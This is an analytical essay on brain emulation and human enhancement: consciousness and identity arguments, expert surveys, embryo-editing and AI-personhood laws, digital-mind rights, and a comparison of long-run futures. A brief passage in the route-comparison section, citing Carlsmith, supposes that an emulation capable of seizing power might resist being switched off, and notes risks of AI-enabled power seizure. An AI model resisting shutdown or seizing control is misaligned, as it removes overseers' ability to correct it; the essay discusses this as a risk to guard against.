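John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. People outside the room think the man understands Chinese, but he doesn't. To address brain simulations, Searle changed the example so that the man opens and closes water pipes connected like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. The usual reply is that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, since no single neuron understands Chinese either. The reply is good, but it shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out a conscious emulation.

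Seth thinks only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. In his account, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and brains probably evolved to make such guesses because this kept bodies alive. Emotions are largely guesses about the state of the body. Every cell, including each neuron, also constantly rebuilds and maintains itself, which a computer doesn't do. Seth suggests that all experience may rest on a basic feeling of being alive, and simulating these processes wouldn't make a computer alive.

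Seth says his arguments don't disprove the rival view. They are weakest where they infer what all consciousness requires from how human consciousness arose. Human memory also evolved to keep bodies alive, yet computers can remember things. Seth would answer that remembering is something a system does, while consciousness isn't primarily about doing anything. But people who think a simulation could be conscious reject that distinction, so neither side has an argument that should change the other's view much.

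Two Google DeepMind researchers disagree about how much anyone knows about machine consciousness. Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist, thinks no computational system will ever be conscious, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*. Iulia-Maria Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody can currently answer the question directly, because there is no accepted theory to answer it with.

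### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that one will exist by 2050 at 50 per cent.

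| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-inspired or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| None will ever exist | – | 20% |

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea of digital minds seriously. This seems to have affected the results, since researchers on digital minds gave a median chance of 50.5 per cent that one would exist by 2040, while forecasters gave 15 per cent, though there were only seven of them. A larger 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers found that 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100, according to Eric Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness*.

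Philosophers are less united than Karnofsky suggests. He expects the vast majority of physicalists, who made up 56.5 per cent of philosophers in one survey, to agree that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. But in a 2020 survey cited by Caviola and Saad, only 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, though it was still the most popular position.

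An accurate emulation seems more likely than not to be conscious, but a future that depended entirely on this would be a huge gamble. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion biological people and a trillion digital ones, and the digital ones have only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. The digital future has ten times the expected number of conscious people, but a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Keeping a biological population as well would avoid that outcome and sacrifice little.

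### Whether the volunteer survives

A conscious copy might still be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experience as he does, but Chalmers would still die if he were killed. The scan would destroy a volunteer's brain, so whether she survives depends on whether the copy is her. Identity matters less for most other purposes. A copy with the right values could work on alignment whoever it was, and a happy population is just as happy if its members are new people. Karnofsky says a copy of him would "sort of" be him, but that "it doesn't really matter much."

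On biological views, a person continues only as long as their living brain or body does. A destructive scan therefore kills the volunteer, and the emulation is a new person with the volunteer's memories. On psychological views, a person continues through memories, intentions and character, with earlier mental states causing later ones. The volunteer would then wake up in software, much as she might after an operation.

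Copying makes psychological views harder to defend. Suppose a laboratory scans Ana's brain and starts two emulations from the same file. Both remember being Ana, but they can't both be her, because they would then be the same person as each other, even though they may soon have different thoughts and moods. Some philosophers say that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. A single emulation could be Ana on this view, but two equally close ones would tie, so neither would be her. It would be odd for Ana's survival to depend on whether a technician started the program once or twice.

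Derek Parfit's solution was to deny that identity is what matters. He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half in a different body. The original person isn't identical to either resulting person, but she is psychologically continuous with both, and Parfit thought this continuity contained what matters in ordinary survival. On his view, the two emulations would be a double success for Ana. The hardest case for him is a scan that leaves the original alive, because few people would agree to be killed just because a perfect copy of them existed. Parfit could reply that this fear is a habit formed in a world without copies. He may be right, but people would find it very hard to stop feeling that fear.

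The answer also affects how to judge an economy of short-lived copies. Suppose an employer deletes a copy after an eight-hour shift, while another copy of her lives on. If Parfit is right, she loses little more than the memory of one day. If each copy is a separate person, deleting her is killing someone, and such an economy would do this to a large part of its workforce every day.

Slow replacement offers the best argument that a person would survive uploading. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one step kills him, especially as neurons die all the time in ordinary life. If no step kills him, he is still there at the end. The replacement could then be sped up from years to hours to seconds, until it happened all at once and looked much like a destructive scan.

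An opponent can reply that Dave survives only because of the intermediate stages. A ship stays the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, but a new ship built to the same plan is a different ship. Survival might also come in degrees, so that each step takes away a little of Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement, though nobody knows how to do it.

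| View | One copy from a destructive scan | Two copies from a destructive scan | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Dies | Dies, though it is unclear when |
| Psychological | Survives | Unclear, since both have an equal claim | Survives |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Probably dies, because of the tie | Survives |
| Parfit | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving |

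All four rows assume that the copy is conscious. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those with a biological view.

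### Whether the memories would survive

On psychological views, the volunteer can survive as the copy only if the scan captures her memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 about how the brain stores memories. Of these, 33 were experts on memory storage and 279 had presented work at a neuroscience conference. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections.

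Respondents were less sure that anyone could retrieve the memories. The median respondent saw a 41 per cent chance that an animal's brain, perfectly preserved with chemical fixatives and then cold storage, would still hold enough information to decode at least some memories. Few estimates were near the median; they clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that an emulation built from such a brain could reproduce the animal's memory-based behaviour was 40 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive, which nobody can do for a whole human brain.

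Only 12 per cent of the memory experts and 7 per cent of the others replied to the invitation, so the sample may be unusual. But the invitation mentioned only memory, so it probably didn't especially attract emulation enthusiasts. The respondents were more cautious than people in the emulation field, as their median date for the first human emulation was about 2125, roughly 30 years after the latest date in Schons's range.

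A volunteer could combine the three surveys into a very rough estimate. The chance that the copy has her memories is 40 per cent, and the chance that a brain simulation can be conscious is 88 per cent. Of the philosophers who took a side on the teleporter, 55 per cent chose survival. Multiplying these gives

0.40 × 0.88 × 0.55 ≈ 0.19

or about one chance in five. Three different groups answered three different questions, so the result isn't a real probability, and it assumes perfect preservation and a technology that doesn't exist. But odds anywhere near that would be terrible for a healthy person and might well appeal to a dying one.

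### Copies made from words and behaviour

People who want to keep their brains might hope that a record of their lives would be enough to copy them. Chalmers discusses a superintelligence that reconstructs a dead person from videos, writings, medical scans, genes and the memories of friends. He thinks that if it could work out how the person's brain was organised, the result would raise much the same questions as a delayed upload.

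Today's "digital twins" are far simpler. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person. The models matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the models did 85 per cent as well (69 ÷ 81). Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 per cent on the same measure, which means much of the resemblance came from those facts.

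*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported tougher tests, which compared people with their twins in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only demographic facts did just as well. If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" will score highly even with no information about the person it is imitating. Correlation is a better test because it measures whether the twins differ from one another in the same way the people do. The average correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so better records may produce better twins.

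Even a twin with a perfect score wouldn't be the same person. A wife of forty years might predict her husband's survey answers as well as he could, but nobody would think he lived on in her after his death. The arguments that emulations could be conscious also give very little support to the idea that a twin is conscious. Chalmers's argument requires the same internal organisation, but the twin's makers tried to match only the person's answers. On a psychological view of identity, the twin would need the person's own memories, including the many that never came up in a two-hour interview.

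## Laws and institutions for enhanced and digital people

Governments have regulated work on human embryos for decades, but hardly any law deals with people who run on computers. A child with edited genes would be a legal person from birth, while a digital copy of a person might legally be software that belongs to whoever owns the computer.

### Editing embryos

Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States, as NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) notes, but the ban depends on a rider that Congress must renew every year in its annual spending bill. The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear clinical trials of new treatments, from accepting applications for trials that would involve making or altering human embryos to carry heritable genetic changes. Congress has included it since the 2016 fiscal year, according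 to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). In 2019, a House subcommittee dropped the rider and the full committee restored it about two weeks later, as Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?* recounts. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* lists it again in the spending legislation for 2027.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act permanently bans clinics from transferring an embryo with altered DNA to a woman, with a licensed exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. Scientists may edit embryos for research under licence, but can't keep them alive beyond 14 days. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. It has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. South Africa's 2024 research ethics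 guidelines set conditions for research on heritable editing, which some scholars took as permission. But its National Health Act bans manipulating an embryo's genes for reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers editing.

In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. ISCT (2025), one of the three, said that nobody had shown the method to be safe, that few patients needed it given how fast other treatments were improving, and that there was no global agreement on the ethics. The three groups repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies trying to normalise such editing. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International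 call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. A moratorium until 2035 might delay strong genetic enhancement less than it seems, because laboratory work and monkey trials would take up much of that time anyway, and Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) objects specifically to clinical use.

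At least two American companies are working on embryo editing despite the ban. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited disorders in their families. Its launch announcement describes it as "solely focused on research". Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, according to *Otroci po naročilu* on the Slovenian site Bibaleze. It has considered early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

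Both companies say they want to prevent disease, but some of the people around them are also interested in raising intelligence. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter and stronger. Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project organised the meeting. The American rider treats both aims alike. If Congress allowed editing for severe disease, it would have to decide whether laboratories could also use it to raise intelligence.

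### Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence

The rider doesn't cover embryo selection, because choosing an embryo doesn't change its genes. No other federal law limits which traits American parents may select for, so companies in the US can sell rankings of embryos by predicted IQ. British clinics may test embryos only for a few purposes, mainly to avoid serious inherited conditions. German law is similarly strict.

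British patients get round the rule by asking their clinic for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company, The Guardian reported in 2025. The clinic is still not allowed to choose an embryo for its predicted IQ, but it can't easily tell why a couple prefers one healthy embryo to another. A ban on selection is therefore much harder to enforce than a ban on editing, because editing needs a laboratory willing to break the law.

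### Implants and brain data

Regulators treat brain implants as medical devices. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant in people, and must show that it is reasonably safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. Someone who can't move or speak may gain enough from typing 20 words a minute to justify brain surgery. A healthy person can already type faster than that, so the same implant would offer them almost no benefit to justify the risk of bleeding or infection.

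American law doesn't forbid enhancement outright. Once a device is on sale for patients, doctors may generally use it for other purposes, though the company may not advertise those uses. Healthy people might first get implants this way, without any trial to show whether the implants help people like them.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, discourage non-medical use in children, and stop employers from using brain data to monitor productivity. Some places already have binding rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and its Supreme Court later ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California have added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws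 cover.

These privacy laws would probably not protect someone whose brain a laboratory had scanned for emulation. Colorado and California define neural data as information obtained by measuring the nervous system's activity, but the scan would record the structure of dead tissue. The person would also be legally dead, and such laws mostly protect the living.

### Would bans on AI personhood cover a copied human?

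The law would be an obstacle at the scanning stage, before any emulation ran. Because the scan destroys the brain, scanning a living volunteer would be homicide in most places, even with her consent. Countries that allow assisted dying generally require a grave illness, which would rule out a healthy alignment researcher. A laboratory could wait until a volunteer died naturally and treat her body as a donation to science, but her brain would start to decay within minutes. Her emulation would then be the copy of a dead woman and would need a claim to legal rights other than being her.

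Several American states have passed laws that could defeat such a claim. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personhood or declare that it can't be conscious, and four of these have become law. Their sponsors had other aims. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces the Idaho and Utah laws to a backlash against legal rights for animals and nature. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that sponsors of newer bills cite religion, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their software for harm. It also reports that many of the bills share nearly identical text.

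Tennessee's law has the clearest consequences for emulations. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) proposed that the definition of "person" exclude AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". The version enacted in April 2026 has the same list, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An emulation is a software program running on computer hardware, so it would not be a person under this definition, even if it didn't count as AI.

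Utah's law would probably have the same result. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) bars courts and other government bodies from recognising personhood in AI or an inanimate object. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) defined a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens. A lawyer could argue that an emulation belongs to the species because it has a human mind, but a judge would probably reject that argument because an emulation has no cells or DNA.

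Idaho's law leaves more room for argument. Under section 5-346 of the state's code, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, AI and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", but the section defines neither term. An emulated woman could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial because it came from a human, and that she isn't asking Idaho to grant her personhood because she has been a person since birth. The second argument works only if the court accepts that she is the same person as the volunteer. Most philosophers might not accept this, since in the 2020 PhilPapers survey about twice as many thought uploading would kill a person as thought the person would survive it.

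North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) also excludes AI and inanimate objects from the meaning of "person", but it includes every individual. The state code's *Other general definitions* defines an individual as "a human being", which a court could read as including or excluding digital people. AI Frontiers counts the bill as a ban on AI personhood. Liebman reads it more narrowly, as a definition for interpreting the state's statutes. He seems to be right, since the legislature removed the words that would have prohibited personhood.

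Ohio's House Bill 469, which was still in committee in March 2026 (Ohio Legislature, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*), would go further than any of these. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the bill would apply to any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which fairly describes an emulation. Such software could not marry, own property or run a company. The law would attribute any assets associated with it to whoever developed or operated it, so an emulated woman's earnings would legally belong to the laboratory that ran her.

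Later legislatures could repeal all these laws, and no state can narrow the meaning of "person" in the US Constitution. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of the laws expires or requires a review as the science changes, and suggests a ten-year limit. It also reports that an animal rights group has challenged Utah's law in court. A simpler remedy for emulations is to add a sentence leaving open the status of software copied from a human brain.

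It is reasonable to worry that legal personhood for AI would let people escape responsibility. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the bill, announced in September 2026, would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. This objection is persuasive for a commercial product, because its maker could blame a "person" with no money. AI Frontiers replies that an AI system with its own assets would have something to lose by breaking the law. The Pope's objection is weaker for an emulated human, who could understand the law and answer for what she did. But a company that could pause or edit her would have to share the blame for anything she did under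 its control.

### Consent, ownership and deletion

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) contains the most detailed proposals for governing digital people. It argues that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A court would struggle to apply this principle, since nobody can yet check whether an emulation has any experience. *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) suggests a more practical rule, that people should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If that assumption is wrong, society would waste some effort on protecting software, but without the rule people might torture an emulation that could suffer and had no way to prove it.

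Bostrom and Shulman also think nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting. They add that consent isn't enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited workforce. An employer could also keep asking until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose a woman would refuse a miserable job 99 times out of 100, depending on her mood. If an employer started 300 copies of her in slightly different states and asked each one, it would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It could then delete the others and copy the one who agreed. A useful law would need to control how often employers could ask and let every copy change her mind later.

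Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation can erase or alter it. Bostrom and Shulman note that stealing a copy could amount to kidnapping, and that the thief could hide the copy on a private machine. They conclude that society would have to monitor any computer able to run a digital mind. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors who report crimes and then lose their memories of everything else they saw. This might work under an honest government, but a dishonest one could change what the inspectors look for, and it would already have access to every computer.

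Existing law protects a person's voice better than it would protect a copied mind. According to the law firm Orrick, everyone in Tennessee has a property right in their own name, photograph, voice and likeness, and can sue someone who distributes software made mainly to imitate them without permission. A living singer could sue under this law if someone copied her voice, but an emulation of her would need a legal person to sue on its behalf.

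Digital people would often face deletion. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect economic pressure to replace older minds with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. The law could require owners to store minds instead of deleting them. The cheapest cloud storage costs roughly $1 per terabyte a month, so storing a 2,000-terabyte emulation would cost about $24,000 a year. Copies from the same scan would share most of their data, so each extra copy might cost much less to store. But storage helps only if someone eventually restarts the mind, and the law would have to specify who pays for that.

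### Crimes, wills and votes

Copies complicate punishment because they share a past. Bostrom and Shulman compare this with holding a person responsible for what she did years ago, and think closely related copies might share some responsibilities. If a woman commits fraud and then makes a copy, both remember doing it and both may deserve punishment. If only the copy commits fraud, the original seems innocent, unless she planned it before making the copy. Judges would also have to specify whether a sentence is measured in calendar time or in the time the prisoner experiences. A digital person running at five times human speed would experience ten calendar years as fifty.

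Inheritance is easier, because the law could treat a person and her copies as one heir. Suppose a man leaves his estate equally to his son and daughter, and the daughter has nine copies. If each copy counts as a child, the son receives one-eleventh. If the daughter and her copies share one portion, he receives half, much as many legal systems already let grandchildren divide a dead parent's share. The scanned person's own estate is a harder problem, because it would pass to her heirs before her emulation woke up. Before the scan, she could put her money into a company owned by a trusted friend. AI Frontiers notes that current personhood bans don't address whether a non-person can run a company. Her emulation might therefore be able to manage the money, although Ohio's bill would prevent this.

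Voting is more difficult because copying could decide elections. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. For example, a candidate losing by 490,000 votes to 510,000 could win by making 20,001 copies of one loyal supporter. Running the copies for an hour would cost about $800 million at the $40,000 an hour estimated for each early emulation, but only about $200,000 if that price fell to $10.

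| Rule | Votes held by one woman and her 999 copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1,000 | Rich people could buy elections |
| One vote shared between them | 1 | Copies who had lived apart for decades would still have a thousandth of a vote each |
| Full vote after 18 years | 1 at first, then 1,000 | Someone patient could still do it, and fast copies would wait up to 90 years of their own time |
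| Licences for copying | As many as the government allowed | The government would choose its own electorate |

A shared vote that gradually became separate votes would probably be the fairest of these, combined with a limit on how many copies anyone could make. Bostrom and Shulman would accept political restrictions on illegally made copies, to remove the incentive to make them. Those copies would lose their rights because of someone else's crime, so the restrictions should at least be temporary.

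Welfare payments have the same problem. If a government has $10 billion a year for a million residents, each gets $10,000. If the population doubles every year, each resident gets less than $10 after ten years. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that digital minds might benefit far more than humans from the same resources. In their example, the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year, which would give the digital minds a powerful claim to that energy. At the costs estimated for early emulations, the comparison would favour humans.

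*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* discusses giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and keeping 0.01 per cent for humans. Once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, humans would be as rich in total as they are now. But they would have very little power to stop digital minds from taking their share, so the arrangement would depend on laws that digital minds had no need to obey.

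*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being that has an unusually strong claim with a large group of beings that have ordinary claims. The criticism is fair, and it matters for the law because a million copies of a digital person might together deserve more of a public budget than one human, but that wouldn't entitle any one copy to win a lawsuit against that human.

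*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the propositions are too conservative and human-centred, because they adapt ideas about human rights to a world where those ideas may no longer make sense. In a reply on LessWrong, a co-author called the list the remains of an abandoned book. The objection may be right about minds designed from scratch, but it is weaker for copied humans, who would at first want much the same protections as everyone else.

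An emulation might be unable to leave the computer it runs on without the owner's permission. Votes, or some other form of power over the owner, would therefore matter more to it than to a customer who can leave a company. Some people doubt that digital people need democracy. A commenter on *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* wrote that he has no power over Google and doesn't miss it, but he can stop using Google.

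### Who gets access

Wealth already affects who can use enhancement. Embryo screening for IQ can cost $50,000, and American public insurance generally pays only for treating illness, so it would not cover an implant for a healthy person. A ban in one country would limit enhancement to people who could afford to travel or send their data abroad. But the ban would also reduce the number of enhanced children, so the gap between rich and poor might be smaller than in an open market with no subsidies.

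Public funding could widen access at a manageable cost. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. Offering IVF and embryo screening to a tenth of those families, at an assumed $25,000 each, would cost $9 billion a year for an average gain of a few IQ points. Demand might be much lower, because few couples who can conceive naturally would want the hormone injections and egg collection. A better first use of public money would be genetic research on people of non-European ancestry, because today's genetic scores work less well for these families regardless of their income. Governments that fund enhancement might also be tempted to decide which traits parents should choose. They could reduce that danger by paying for safety research and screening while letting parents choose the traits or decline altogether.

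At early prices, running one digital person for an hour a day would cost about $15 million a year, so no government could offer emulation to everyone. If emulation were left to the market, the first digital people might be billionaires who never had to die or give up their wealth. A ban would prevent that, but it would also deny the technology to dying people it might have saved. Countries already face a similar shortage of organs for transplant, and most forbid selling organs and allocate them by medical need and waiting time. They could allocate the first places on publicly funded computers in the same way.

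## How the routes compare for the long-run future

Good laws would make any future with enhanced or digital people safer, but people still have to choose which future to aim for. They could enhance themselves biologically, run as emulations, build an aligned superintelligence and stay in charge of it without changing themselves, or limit AI to tools and not build superintelligence. These four routes differ in who ends up with power, whether human values survive and can still improve, whether people can undo mistakes, and how many good lives become possible.

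### Stages and destinations

A route can help us reach a good long-run outcome without being one itself. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes the outcomes he wants from "waystations" that would make them easier to reach. In the best outcome, people keep control of AI and get the main benefits of superintelligence, while in "costly non-failure" they keep control but give up some of those benefits. His waystations include a global pause, enhanced human researchers, and AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

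He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough restraint to stand still until the way is clear. For AI, these correspond to safety research, the ability to judge risks, and limits on development. Enhanced people might improve safety research and judge risks better, but they wouldn't make anyone limit development.

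Carlsmith also doubts that human motives would make enhanced people or emulations safe. He thinks people feel safe around one another largely because society can stop any individual, and that history doesn't show that humans usually turn down power they could easily seize. An emulation that could take over the world would therefore need the same checks as an AI that could. It might be less willing than a well-trained AI to let someone switch it off.

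### Surviving and doing well

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes two ways to improve the future. People can make humanity more likely to survive, or they can make the future better if it does. In its simplest form,

expected value = P × V

where P is the chance of survival and V is how good a surviving future would be, as a share of the best possible one. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which raising V from 10 to 12.5 per cent does as much good as removing every threat to survival. That is true if P is 80 per cent, since 0.8 × 12.5 is 10. If P is only 50 per cent, V would have to double to 20 per cent to do as much good. People who expect an AI takeover therefore have more reason to put survival first, while people who expect alignment to go well should worry more about who will control the aligned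 AI.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a rich and peaceful civilisation could easily miss most of what it might have achieved. They model the future's value as several factors multiplied together, each between 0 and 1. If there are ten factors and each is 0.8, the future is worth about 11 per cent of the best possible one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The omission matters most for emulation, because an owner could copy a miserable person as easily as a happy one.

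In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society in a good position to find its way to an excellent future. It would have wealth, knowledge, peace and very little risk of catastrophe, and would keep many options open. MacAskill doesn't want people to choose a perfect society now, because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. A commenter asked how aiming for viatopia would differ in practice from solving urgent problems one at a time. With emulation, for example, someone solving problems one at a time might let cheap digital people gradually replace biological ones, while someone aiming for viatopia would want to keep both populations until people knew more about consciousness.

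### Stopping at tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without building AGI. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and very high capability in one system. AlphaGo is highly capable but only plays Go, while a small language model is general but not very capable. He would allow systems like these and forbid those that strongly combine all three properties. Developers of the more autonomous tools would have to estimate how often those tools would fail and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machines.

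Aguirre would give scientists better tools instead of replacing them. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4, which is good evidence that narrow systems can do important science. But in 2025 he thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of that time. AI agents have since become much more autonomous and capable, so governments would now have to restrict existing systems or accept a riskier limit.

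*Keep the Future Human* also argues that waiting would do little harm, because almost everyone could enjoy superintelligence once it was safe. That is true if "everyone" includes future generations, but much less so for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million avoidable deaths. That equals the expected deaths from an extra 7.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, reply that narrow AI can speed up medicine, and that dying people can have their brains preserved until someone can revive them. Brain preservation is a gamble, since neuroscientists disagree about whether even a perfectly preserved brain would hold readable memories.

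Relying on tools alone looks better as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement. Aguirre expects any AI capability that someone develops to spread eventually, because it is useful software. If a ban on superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Even Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds.

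### Ordinary people in charge of superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that aligned AI would not solve every other problem. Whoever controlled it might seize power. People would also have to settle what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space, possibly while AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. The essay compares that pace to living through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

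Superintelligent advisers would help, but the people in charge would still have to understand the advice. If events sped up tenfold, emulations running at five times human speed would experience only a twofold speed-up. That might make them better decision-makers, but putting them in charge would take control away from ordinary humans.

Early mistakes could also become permanent. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, describes how a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. For example, a government secure for five years might use that time to build an AI police force that kept it secure for fifty. The essay also raises the hope that short periods of careful reflection could lead to longer ones in the same way.

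The table compares the four routes on the assumption that each one works technically.

| Route | Who holds power | Human values | Undoing mistakes | Good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented biological humans | A few enhanced people at first, then many if access is open | Probably close to today's, less surely at extreme levels | Change is slow enough to stop, but children inherit edited genes | Billions, until people settle space |
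| Emulated people | Whoever controls the computers | Start close to the original's, but copying and editing can shift them | Backups can restore individuals, but rulers might never leave | Vastly more, if emulations are conscious |
| Aligned superintelligence with ordinary humans in charge | Whoever the AI obeys | Depend on those people, who could learn from good advice | Possible until someone locks in their rule | Potentially the most, since AI could make the other routes available |
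| AI tools only | Existing governments and companies | Continue to change as they do now | Mostly possible, unless the ban fails | Billions, with healthier lives |

### If nothing slows AI

If AI development continues unchecked, aligned superintelligence ranks first because the alternatives would arrive too late. Genetically enhanced children would still be growing up, and human emulation would probably have to wait for AGI. A future with only AI tools is impossible unless someone stops companies from building more than tools. Tools could still help people test AI systems and negotiate limits on them, though Carlsmith points out that better tools may not achieve much if governments lack political will.

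Enhanced people wouldn't keep up with AI for long even if they arrived in time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supports connecting brains directly to computers, but thinks this would let people keep up for only a couple of extra decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that emulations would lose to minds designed for computers unless they became radically non-human themselves. At best, either route might give people more time to make AI safe.

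Much therefore depends on which parts of alignment research AI can do. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought distinguishes running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. He expects AI to automate the experiments fairly soon. The conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable way to check progress, but he thinks AI that did it well would come close to solving the whole problem. If AI can't do this work, enhanced people would be extremely valuable, but in this scenario nobody would have had time to create them.

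### If a pause lasts for decades

In a long pause on AGI, people would start with AI tools alone and then have to decide whether to add anything else. Aguirre thinks AI can bring out the genius of millions of ordinary people, which would make augmentation an optional benefit of the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares think those people would still fail to solve alignment, which would make augmentation the main reason to pause.

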